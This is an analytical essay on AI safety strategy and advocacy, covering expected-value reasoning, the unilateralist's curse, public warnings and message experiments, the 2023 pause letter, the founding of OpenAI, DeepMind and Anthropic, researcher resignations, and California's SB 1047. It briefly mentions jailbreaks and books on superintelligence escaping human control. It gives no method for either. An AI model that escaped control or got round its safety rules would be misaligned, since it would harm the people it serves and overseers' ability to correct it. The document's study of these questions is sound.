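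When the odds are this close to even, a small error in estimating the size of the effects can change whether the expected value is positive or negative. An effort with a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected value of +2. If the possible harm is 105 units, the expected value is −0.45. At 60 to 40, the expected value stays positive until the possible harm is one and a half times the possible benefit.

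Wiblin thought odds of 60 to 40 were realistic for some work if it was judged by its effects over 20 to 50 years, though he expected most of it to make no difference. Karnofsky agreed that a smaller scope made such odds more reasonable, but said most people who go into AI safety hope to affect much more than that. Wiblin also found the doubts less persuasive about the field as a whole, since doubling every kind of safety project should produce more and better work. As with groups A and B, an individual project can do harm while the whole movement does good, or the reverse.

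### Acting while the sign is unknown

Asking about a nearer outcome is often the most useful first step. A funder can ask whether a campaign lowers the chance of a serious AI accident in the next ten years, rather than whether it improves the whole future. This question is easier to answer, but answering it well doesn't show that the campaign did net good over the long term.

In robust decision making, which RAND researchers have used under deep uncertainty, analysts test each plan in many possible futures instead of predicting one. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails, then try to improve it or find another that does acceptably well in more futures. They can compare plans by regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result available in that future.

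| Plan | Regulators resist industry pressure | Large companies shape the rules | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict licensing law | +10 | −8 | 8 |
| Reporting rule | +4 | −1 | 6 |
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 10 |

DiGiovanni's rule doesn't rank either plan above the other if either future could have any probability from 0 to 1. A funder who wants to avoid large regrets would choose the reporting rule. But suppose someone thinks of a third future, in which licensing prevents a disaster and is worth +30, while the reporting rule is worth +5. The reporting rule's largest regret then rises to 25, and licensing becomes the better choice by this standard. Robust decision making helps people find weaknesses in a plan, but they can't use it to test the plan in futures nobody has thought of.

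An uncertain policy can also be worth trying if it can be reversed. Suppose a law is equally likely to do 3 units of good or 4 units of harm a year. If it cannot be repealed and lasts ten years, its expected value is −5. If legislators can recognise a bad law and repeal it after two years, the expected value rises to +11, because the bad version does 8 units of harm instead of 40. If they manage this only half the time, the expected value is +3. The law is worth trying if the chance that they would repeal a bad version is above about 31%.

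Karnofsky warns that keeping options open in politics isn't neutral. When a law gives the government a power it doesn't use yet, nobody knows who will govern later or what they will do with that power, so the law may be less cautious than it looks. A law that expires unless legislators renew it is easier to reverse than one that lasts until they repeal it, though the campaign for it may still cause lasting resentment.

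A funder could also study a campaign before deciding whether to support it. Suppose the campaign is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 12 units of harm, so its expected value is −1. If a study costs the equivalent of 1 unit of good and correctly predicts the outcome 80% of the time, funding the campaign only after a favourable result raises the expected value to +1.8, including the cost of the study. Greaves and MacAskill use similar reasoning to defend spending on research, or saving money until better opportunities appear, even if no direct way to help the distant future looks good now.

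Studying the effects first works only if the study can detect them and its results arrive in time. Research can also have side effects, and people may misuse the results. DiGiovanni adds that waiting to learn more may lead only to an action that is better than nothing but can't be ranked against what we would otherwise have done. However, a study can often rule out some of the worst near-term effects of a law, which is a good reason to pay for one before starting a campaign that can't be undone.

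### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful act tends to happen more often when several people or groups can each carry it out alone. Suppose five groups are each considering a publicity stunt that would do net harm, and each has an independent 20% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that none makes this mistake is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. With ten groups it would be about 89%.

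A group that finds itself alone in favour of such an act should therefore consider why the others declined. Suppose the stunt was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, and each group judges independently and is right 80% of the time. If four groups reject it and the fifth likes it, the chance that it is good is only about 1.5%. This applies only if the other groups decided against the stunt because they thought it was bad. They may never have thought of it, or may have lacked the money.

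Groups can reduce the danger by agreeing to act only if a majority approves. In this example, a harmful stunt would then go ahead about 6% of the time and a good one about 94% of the time. Letting any single group veto a stunt would almost always prevent a harmful one, but would also stop a good one 67% of the time.

A vote helps much less if the groups make the same mistakes. AI safety groups often read the same research and talk to the same people, so they may all overlook the same danger. If their mistakes always coincided, a harmful stunt would go ahead 20% of the time whether they voted or acted alone. Advocates would therefore learn more by also consulting people outside their movement, including some who expect to oppose the campaign.

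## Public warnings about AI and the risk of backlash

Advocates who tell the public that AI could kill everyone hope to create pressure for safety laws. Critics, including some who also fear AI, think these warnings may produce the wrong laws, encourage governments to race to build AI, or make AI a partisan issue.

In late 2026 much of this argument was about a strategy called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explains it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). People who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and take their concerns to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander had come out against this. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agreed with Alexander, arguing that if the leading companies paused, the trailing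 ones would catch up and companies would take more risks. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker promised that this had no influence on it.)

Decker's argument is a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against warning the public, since people can do either without the other. Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a reply defending SURA. The effects of public warnings should therefore be assessed separately.

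### How a warning could backfire

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* is a blog post by someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments prevent it. The author later added that the post no longer fully represents their views. The author's main worry is that legislators will regulate AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. For example, if advocates persuaded legislators to act against "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), companies would spend billions on preventing them and keep building more powerful systems, so the law would cause only a short delay.

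The advocates now have to admit to the same legislators that they had a bigger worry all along. Legislators who agreed to delay AI's economic benefits until companies fixed jailbreaks may be annoyed to hear that they must keep waiting because of a different problem. By then the AI companies will be lobbying on the other side, and the dispute could easily become partisan.

The author also thinks that intelligence agencies will hear claims about what AI can do "ten times louder" than claims about its dangers. A campaigner who says that AI could soon hack anything may make a government want to get that AI first. Careless warnings can also damage advocates' credibility. One campaign group had a page predicting that criminals would probably use AI to hack literally everything and cause society to collapse. The group changed the page after talking with the author, who thought any cybersecurity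 expert would dismiss the prediction.

The author proposes explaining the risk of extinction openly, so this is mainly an argument against warnings that conceal what advocates fear most. A commenter defended imperfect rules because they establish that AI is an unsafe industry that needs oversight. The commenter imagined being 80% confident that AI will become dangerous slowly. A moderate strategy with a 50% chance of working in that case, and no chance otherwise, would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a radical strategy that has the same chance in every case. The author replied that a few more months won't help, because nobody is close to knowing how to make such AI safe. The two disagree about whether a moderate law makes a stronger one more likely later, and neither offers much evidence.

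In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) complains instead that scenarios about rogue AIs designing superviruses are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't point to any realistic change in policy. Butterick is a lawyer for people suing AI companies over copyright, and so has a professional interest in other kinds of AI harm.

### Too much regulation or too little

Katja Grace thinks people around her worry far too much about regulating AI badly. In her view, too little regulation would be far worse than too much, and if the world stopped developing AI, it would probably start again before long, since people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they are never warm again.

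wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite. On this view, rapid progress in AI depends on enormous and growing investment. A pause would frighten investors away, and once the momentum had gone it would be hard to restart, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips. The post considers never building superintelligence a worse fate than even a moderate risk of extinction.

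Grace seems more likely to be right about investors. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times, though it took years. But a legal ban could last longer than a loss of confidence, because somebody has to repeal it.

Other people object to regulation for reasons that no forecast could answer. Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery as finding the idea of a national or global regime for regulating intelligence so off-putting that its writer would "rather roll the dice". The writer added that living freely counts for a lot as well as surviving. (Reece wasn't sure about all the implications.)

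To illustrate Grace's claim about the stakes, suppose too little regulation would do 100 units of harm and too much would do 1. A campaign of warnings lowers the chance of too little regulation by 1 percentage point, which prevents 1 unit of expected harm, and raises the chance of too much by 30 points, which adds 0.3 units. On balance, the campaign prevents 0.7 units of expected harm, even though it makes excessive regulation much more likely. It would break even if too much regulation did about 3.3 units of harm. If wolajacy is right and the figure is more like 50 units, the campaign does 14 units of net expected harm.

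But if the campaign backfires and raises the chance of too little regulation by 1 point, it does at least 1 unit of harm, and no effect it has on excessive regulation can make up for that. So people who agree with Grace about the stakes have the most reason to worry about a backlash. Her case for warnings also depends on her claim that getting the public involved is not very dangerous. She disagrees with people who, she says, treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that might do anything once awake. Researchers have tested part of this claim by showing people messages about AI and recording how they respond.

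### What the message experiments found

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as making biased decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence that readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about legislatures, which have limited time to divide between subjects.

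In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised people's sense of the danger more than a hopeful one did, but the hopeful message increased support for regulation more, partly because it made people think regulation would work. Both messages had more effect than no message, and the fearful one had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. An advocate who judged the messages only by how much they worried people would have chosen the one that won less support for regulation.

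Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is the wrong subject for public warnings about AI. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

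Participants in this test chose between messages, and there was no comparison group of people who had read none. The results therefore rank the 18 messages but don't show whether any of them won people over or put them off. People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

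A live audience seemed more receptive to talk of extinction. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

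The Harvard survey had no control group, and Soares, one of its authors, was also the speaker. About 180 people attended, but the results cover only the 89 whose answers Kestin and Soares could match before and after the talk. Another 40 answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The audience was also unusual, because its median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction may react very differently from people who see the same argument in a campaign advert.

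The largest of these experiments on a single set of messages was about AI and the economy. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about automation and AI, or to a control group of 3,304 that read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

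The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who began with a favourable view of the technology moved more after reading the pessimistic statement, and those who began with an unfavourable view moved more after reading the optimistic one. These small, sensible shifts fit Grace's view of the public better than the image of the public as a wild god. However, Battiston and colleagues presented the statements as fictitious so that nobody would take them for a real leader's speech. The experiment therefore did not test the polarisation that critics worry about, which they expect to start when one party's leaders adopt the cause and the other party's voters notice.

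| Experiment | People | Control group | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Compared readers of different headlines | More concern about catastrophe, no less about present harms |
| Fear and hope appeals | 1,200 | Yes | Fear raised perceived risk most, hope raised support for regulation most |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | No | Jobs ranked highest, extinction lowest |
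| Kestin and Soares | 89 | No | Average risk estimate rose by 6 points |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 | Yes | Pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points |

### From a survey answer to a law

All of these researchers measured opinions soon after people had read or heard something, before opponents could respond to it or people had time to forget it. Stating an opinion also takes less effort than acting on it. Almost 43% of the people in the three-country experiment said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI, but only about 3% signed when they got a link to it at the end of the survey.

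Even a lasting change in public opinion doesn't determine which laws will pass. Battiston and colleagues found that the pessimistic statement increased support for government intervention in general, but this didn't clearly translate into support for particular policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education. A legislator could try to please these voters with a retraining scheme that doesn't reduce the risk of extinction.

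Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning about jobs and children. They expect public pressure on those subjects to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for stronger measures against its other risks. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* predicts instead that the same pressure will produce laws about jobs and children, after which politicians will think they have dealt with AI. The message test can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept all of its results. Settling it would require following legislators who had passed a law on one AI problem to see whether they became more or less willing to act on another.

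The surveys also leave out most of the people whose reactions could make a warning do serious harm, because a sample of the public contains very few generals or lobbyists. A campaign might backfire because a defence ministry decides to build a more powerful AI in response, or because companies fund organised opposition to the campaign.

Two campaigns with the same survey result can differ in whether they do more good than harm, depending on how much they raise the chance of a government crash programme. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a campaign raises support for intervention by 6.7 points, and a third of that lasts until legislators vote. If each point of lasting support raises the chance of a good safety law by half a percentage point, the campaign raises that chance by about 1.1 percentage points. If the law is worth 10 units, the expected benefit is 0.11 units. Suppose also that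 a crash programme would do 15 units of harm. If the campaign raises the chance of one by 1 percentage point, the expected harm is 0.15 units and the net effect is −0.04. If it raises that chance by only half a percentage point, the net effect is about +0.04.

### The 2023 pause letter

The best-known warning of recent years was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. They also wanted the labs to develop shared safety rules during the pause, with outside experts checking compliance, and they called for new regulators. More than 30,000 people signed,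 including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

No leading company announced a pause. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he criticized the letter and didn't credit it with changing the company's plans, so it would be a mistake to count his statement as a partial success for it.

Politicians did start paying more attention to AI. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on AI legislation called for a world summit on the subject. The White House summoned the heads of leading AI companies in May and announced voluntary safety commitments in July. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November.

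But much else happened in the same months. ChatGPT had come out the previous November and was spreading very fast. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks before the letter appeared, and Italy's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT a few days after the letter. At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about AI's dangers. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kestin and Soares note.

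Polls don't separate these causes. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center's statement, but no poll from before the March letter could have tested the same wording, which dates from May. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the letter and the statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025. If the letter had an effect, it was probably more on politicians and journalists than on the general public.

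The clearest evidence of such an effect comes from the European politicians, who wrote that they agreed with the letter's core message but found parts of it alarmist. Under Wright's test of whether information contributed to a decision, the letter was very likely one of the causes of their call for a summit. They might have called for one without it, since they were already drafting a law on AI and had seen ChatGPT disrupt their plans for it.

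To show that the letter was necessary, a researcher would need dated records from inside the offices that acted, the kind used in process tracing. Emails might show that the politicians had no plan to call for a summit until they read the letter, and that an aide who proposed one after GPT-4 came out had failed to persuade them. The White House calendar might show when staff began preparing for the May meeting. If they started before the letter appeared, the letter can't have been the reason for the meeting, though it might still have made it more urgent.

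In March 2023, before the letter came out, the British government announced a taskforce on models like the one behind ChatGPT. In April it announced £100 million for the taskforce, whose aims included both safety and building up Britain's own capability. A supporter of the letter could therefore cite the taskforce as a success, and a critic could cite it as the start of a race, but the dates show that the letter didn't cause its creation. At most, the letter affected how much money the taskforce got or what it did.

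The letter probably increased attention to AI risk, but only for a short time. Hinton's departure and the Center's statement would have put AI risk in the news by the end of May anyway, so the letter may have brought some political attention forward by up to two months. Its effect was larger if it also encouraged Hinton or the Center's signatories to speak out, and somebody could still ask them whether it did. The organisers wanted more attention, but that attention was a benefit only if it led to something good.

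There is no good reason to conclude that the letter raised or lowered the risk from AI overall. It didn't produce the pause it called for, so any benefit has to come from how politicians responded, and so does most of the harm that critics fear. Politicians funded safety research and also became more interested in having their own powerful AI, but how much the letter contributed to either is unknown.

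*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Signatories of the letter might count this call from the head of Anthropic as a late success, but the first concern Amodei gives is that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer, and someone who had never heard of the letter could have raised the same concern.

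## Safety concern and the founding of AI companies

Some early warnings about AI may have led people to build it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Yudkowsky founded the institute that Soares now heads, and had spent many years warning that such AI could kill everyone. Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, and Altman may have just enjoyed saying this about him, so the claim needs checking against other records.

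### What the founders said and who paid

Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders, has said he went to a 2010 conference run by Yudkowsky's institute hoping to interest the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel, who also gave money to the institute, became DeepMind's first large backer. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had started worrying about AI after reading Yudkowsky, invested too. Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, was also worried and in 2011 called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The people who feared AGI probably helped DeepMind find investors sooner, but they didn't give Hassabis the idea of building AGI, since he already had a plan and was looking for money when he came to the conference.

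The records on OpenAI are better, because Musk sued the company in 2024 and the case went to trial in 2026. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how such a machine could escape control. Three months later he emailed Musk. TechYes' *Musk v altman proved that ai is led by the wrong people* recounts that Altman had been wondering whether anything could "stop humanity from developing AI", had decided that nothing could, and wanted "someone other than google" to do it first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported trial evidence that the two men agreed that year to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

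Musk went further in his testimony, saying he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said that OpenAI exists because Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. In the lawsuit, which he lost, Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission, so he had a reason to make safety sound central to that mission. Altman's blog post and email are better evidence because they are nine years older than the lawsuit.

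The founders had motives besides safety. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that they also feared a single company would monopolise AI, a concern that doesn't depend on expecting AI to kill anyone. By 2017 OpenAI executives were worried that Musk "could become a dictator".

People who feared AI paid for much of OpenAI's early work. Musk gave $38 million, and Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in 2017. Microsoft invested far more, $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

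The link is clearest for Anthropic. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) describes how Dario Amodei debated strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Amodei had worked in technology. By 2017 Amodei was on OpenAI's safety team and feared an arms race between companies. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI and launched Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Most of the $580 million raised in the second round came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose head, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a prominent donor to AI safety.

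Alexander tells this history to show that AI executives didn't invent their fears to raise share prices, and it is good evidence for that. It also supports the critics' charge, since some people started AI companies partly because they were afraid of AI. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI.

### What would have happened without the warnings

If Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had never written about the dangers of AI, events could have gone in three main ways.

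Without the concern about safety, the same people might have founded similar companies later. Hassabis already had his plan, and an ambitious investor like Altman would probably have noticed AI once it started to work. These companies would have taken longer to raise money, and their founders would have thought less about the dangers.

Google might instead have led AI development alone. Musk testified that in 2015 it had all the money, computers and talent for AI. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had built a chatbot but hadn't released it to the general public. Google released one about four months later, which suggests that competition from OpenAI hurried it.

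Google wouldn't necessarily have been more careful if it had had no rivals in AI. It could have taken more time, but it might have seen no reason to. Without the warnings, Legg and others at Google might never have worried about AI, and if Musk's story about Page is true, one of the company's founders didn't mind the worst outcome.

Other companies might have moved just as fast without the warnings about superintelligence. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students built a program that recognised images far better than its rivals, and fears of superintelligence had nothing to do with their work. Google bought their company the next year, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory. If those results would have attracted the money anyway, the warnings mostly changed who ran some of the companies.

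Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI arrives because of the warnings, so the ranges in the last column of this table are made up.

| Without the warnings | Speed | Competitors | Safety practice | Months of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same people, later | Somewhat slower | About as many, later | Less thought about extreme risks at the start | 3 to 12 |
| Google alone | Much slower | One clear leader | Less pressure to hurry, but perhaps less worry too | 12 to 36 |
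| Others at the same pace | About the same | About as many | Few founders motivated by safety | 0 to 3 |

Someone who gives these possibilities 40%, 30% and 30% should expect the warnings to have brought powerful AI forward by about 5 to 17 months. Someone sure that Google would have led alone should expect one to three years.

### Whether the warnings caused OpenAI

Under the NESS test, the warnings were very probably a cause of OpenAI's founding. Four conditions were together enough to start a laboratory in December 2015: Altman's and Musk's fear of what Google would do, Musk's money, researchers willing to join, and methods that were beginning to work. Without the fear, Musk would by his own account have had no reason to give, and the remaining conditions would not have been enough. Bostrom's book contributed to at least Altman's fear, since he was recommending it shortly before he wrote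 to Musk.

This remains true even if Altman would have started an AI company in 2017 just to make money. That company never existed, so it is like the second fire, which arrives after the house has burned down.

The with-and-without comparison gives a less firm answer. If Altman would have started a similar company two years later anyway, the warnings changed the date and probably the founding charter. If Microsoft would have put its $13 billion into another laboratory, something like ChatGPT might have come out only slightly later without OpenAI. The warnings made a large difference only if such a team would have been hard to assemble for any other reason.

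Someone could investigate whether an ordinary start-up could have hired OpenAI's early researchers. Musk says he recruited Ilya Sutskever away from Google. If Sutskever and the others turned down better-paid offers because of OpenAI's promises about safety, an ordinary start-up would have struggled to hire them. If they mainly wanted to work with each other, it might have succeeded.

### Months lost and safety gained

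Bringing powerful AI forward leaves less time to learn how to control it, but the warnings may also have made its developers more careful. The two effects can be compared in percentage points of the risk of catastrophe:

net reduction in risk = G − c × m

Here G is the reduction in risk from having more safety-minded developers, m is the number of months of acceleration, and c is how much each lost month adds to the risk. If c is 0.1 points, losing a year adds 1.2 points.

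| Gain from more careful developers (G) | 3 months sooner | 12 months sooner | 24 months sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | −0.3 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| 1 point | +0.7 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 points | +1.7 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 points | +2.7 | +1.8 | +0.6 |

The break-even line is G = 0.1 × m, so each point of safety is worth ten months of acceleration. With acceleration of 5 to 17 months, the warnings did net good if more careful developers reduced the risk by more than 0.5 to 1.7 points. But c is also uncertain. If it could be anything from 0.05 to 0.3 points, the gain needed lies anywhere between about a quarter of a point and 5 points. (The formula leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner. Amodei, who expects it to cure most major diseases within ten years, would count those too.)

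G depends on how careful a company is compared with whoever would have taken its place. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that "how" people build AI matters enormously in a world where many actors can build it. That is a good argument for a careful company if the company doesn't affect how many others there are or how fast they move. If it makes the others hurry, the comparison can't take their current speed as given, because they would have moved more slowly without it.

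Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, thinks Anthropic did make the others hurry. Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024 and left about two years later, partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. The letter lists three ways in which Anthropic sped up the race:

- It advanced the most capable models itself.
- Chinese companies learned from its models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.
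- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with publishing valuable safety research, working with politicians on regulation, letting outside evaluators work inside the company and delaying its next big training run. Zarkesh's more serious complaint is that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has made cooperation harder. If that is right, the lost cooperation reduces G and could make it negative, in which case Anthropic did net harm no matter how little it sped up AI development.

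G can also shrink over time, while the lost months can't be recovered. Zarkesh says that Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. OpenAI's founders promised to be safer than Google, but their successors weren't bound by that promise.

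Company insiders know the most about G but also have the strongest motives to overestimate it. Zarkesh points out that the more charitably Anthropic's staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own part in the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want him to set the pace while his company is winning.

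### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's appeal

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned. In an accompanying thread of seven posts, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

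Several people at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", although Amodei planned to keep building AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

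A month later, in an open letter, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. He admitted that there are real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than outsiders have. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that none of them is prepared to build AI safely. He also rejected every American company's claim that it has to win the race because only it will use AI morally. Bengio is also recruiting, since he wants some of those who leave to join organisations like LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI.

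People who want the most responsible developer to stay in the lead argue that if careful people stop, careless people will replace them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) reports that many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped by this reasoning. Benton left anyway to join METR, which independently assesses AI risks.

Both sides rely on assumptions about who would replace a departing safety researcher, but they seldom state them. Suppose a researcher prevents 10 units of harm at a company and could prevent 5 elsewhere. If the company hires a replacement who prevents 8, the researcher's departure prevents 3 more units overall, because 2 fewer are prevented at the company and 5 more elsewhere. If the replacement prevents only 2, the departure results in 3 fewer units prevented overall.

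For someone who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, resigning prevents more harm when the replacement is weaker. If such a researcher does 10 units of harm by speeding up the race and the replacement would do 9, resigning prevents only 1. If the replacement would do 4, resigning prevents 6.

Bengio's appeal therefore works best if companies can easily replace their safety researchers but not the people who make models more capable, and the case for staying works best if the reverse is true. Replacements might also be just as skilled but less conscientious, as many who stay assume, in which case leaving would make AI more dangerous without slowing it down. Such replacements are less likely at Anthropic, which tends to hire people who worry about AI. For example, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving there from a foundation that had spent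 years studying AI risk.

The answer also changes with the number of people who leave. A company can replace one researcher with the next-best applicant, but it probably can't replace five hundred that way. If most of Anthropic's safety-minded staff left together, the company might slow down a lot, and the effect would then depend mainly on which rival took the lead. Bengio, who thinks no company is ready, would expect little harm from that change, while someone who thinks Anthropic is much safer than its rivals would expect a great deal.

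A resignation can also have effects that hiring a replacement doesn't undo. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, and his colleagues publicly confirmed parts of it. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of hyping the company for profit. But in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon gave no specific examples of wrongdoing and proposed no legislation. Forlini also quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz's prediction that such vague fear would lead to "terrible policy", but still thought Coxon had made it easier for other researchers to speak.

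People who stay at AI companies can speak out too. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. If they had all resigned years earlier, the same statement would have been one more letter from outsiders. But Marks wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more worried. If so, the companies have been racing while led by their most worried people, which makes it less likely that one more worried employee will slow them down.

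There seem to be no published figures on who replaces people who resign over safety. Their former managers could say how long the jobs stayed empty, and whether their replacements did the same work equally well or ever objected to a release.

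## California's SB 1047 and the political fight that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill meant to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. Legislators passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A year later he signed a milder bill, also by Wiener. By then AI investors and executives had put more than $100 million into a network that opposes strict AI regulation. Defenders of SB 1047 can credit it with the later law, though critics can also blame it for the opposition's funding.

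### What the bill required

According to The Verge Today, the bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune (train further for a particular use). Their developers would have had to publish and follow safety plans, take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling disasters such as biological attacks, and be able to shut down any model they controlled. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) adds that outside auditors would have checked the developers every year. Developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so Kohler and Klaus think the bill would mainly have clarified how to meet it.

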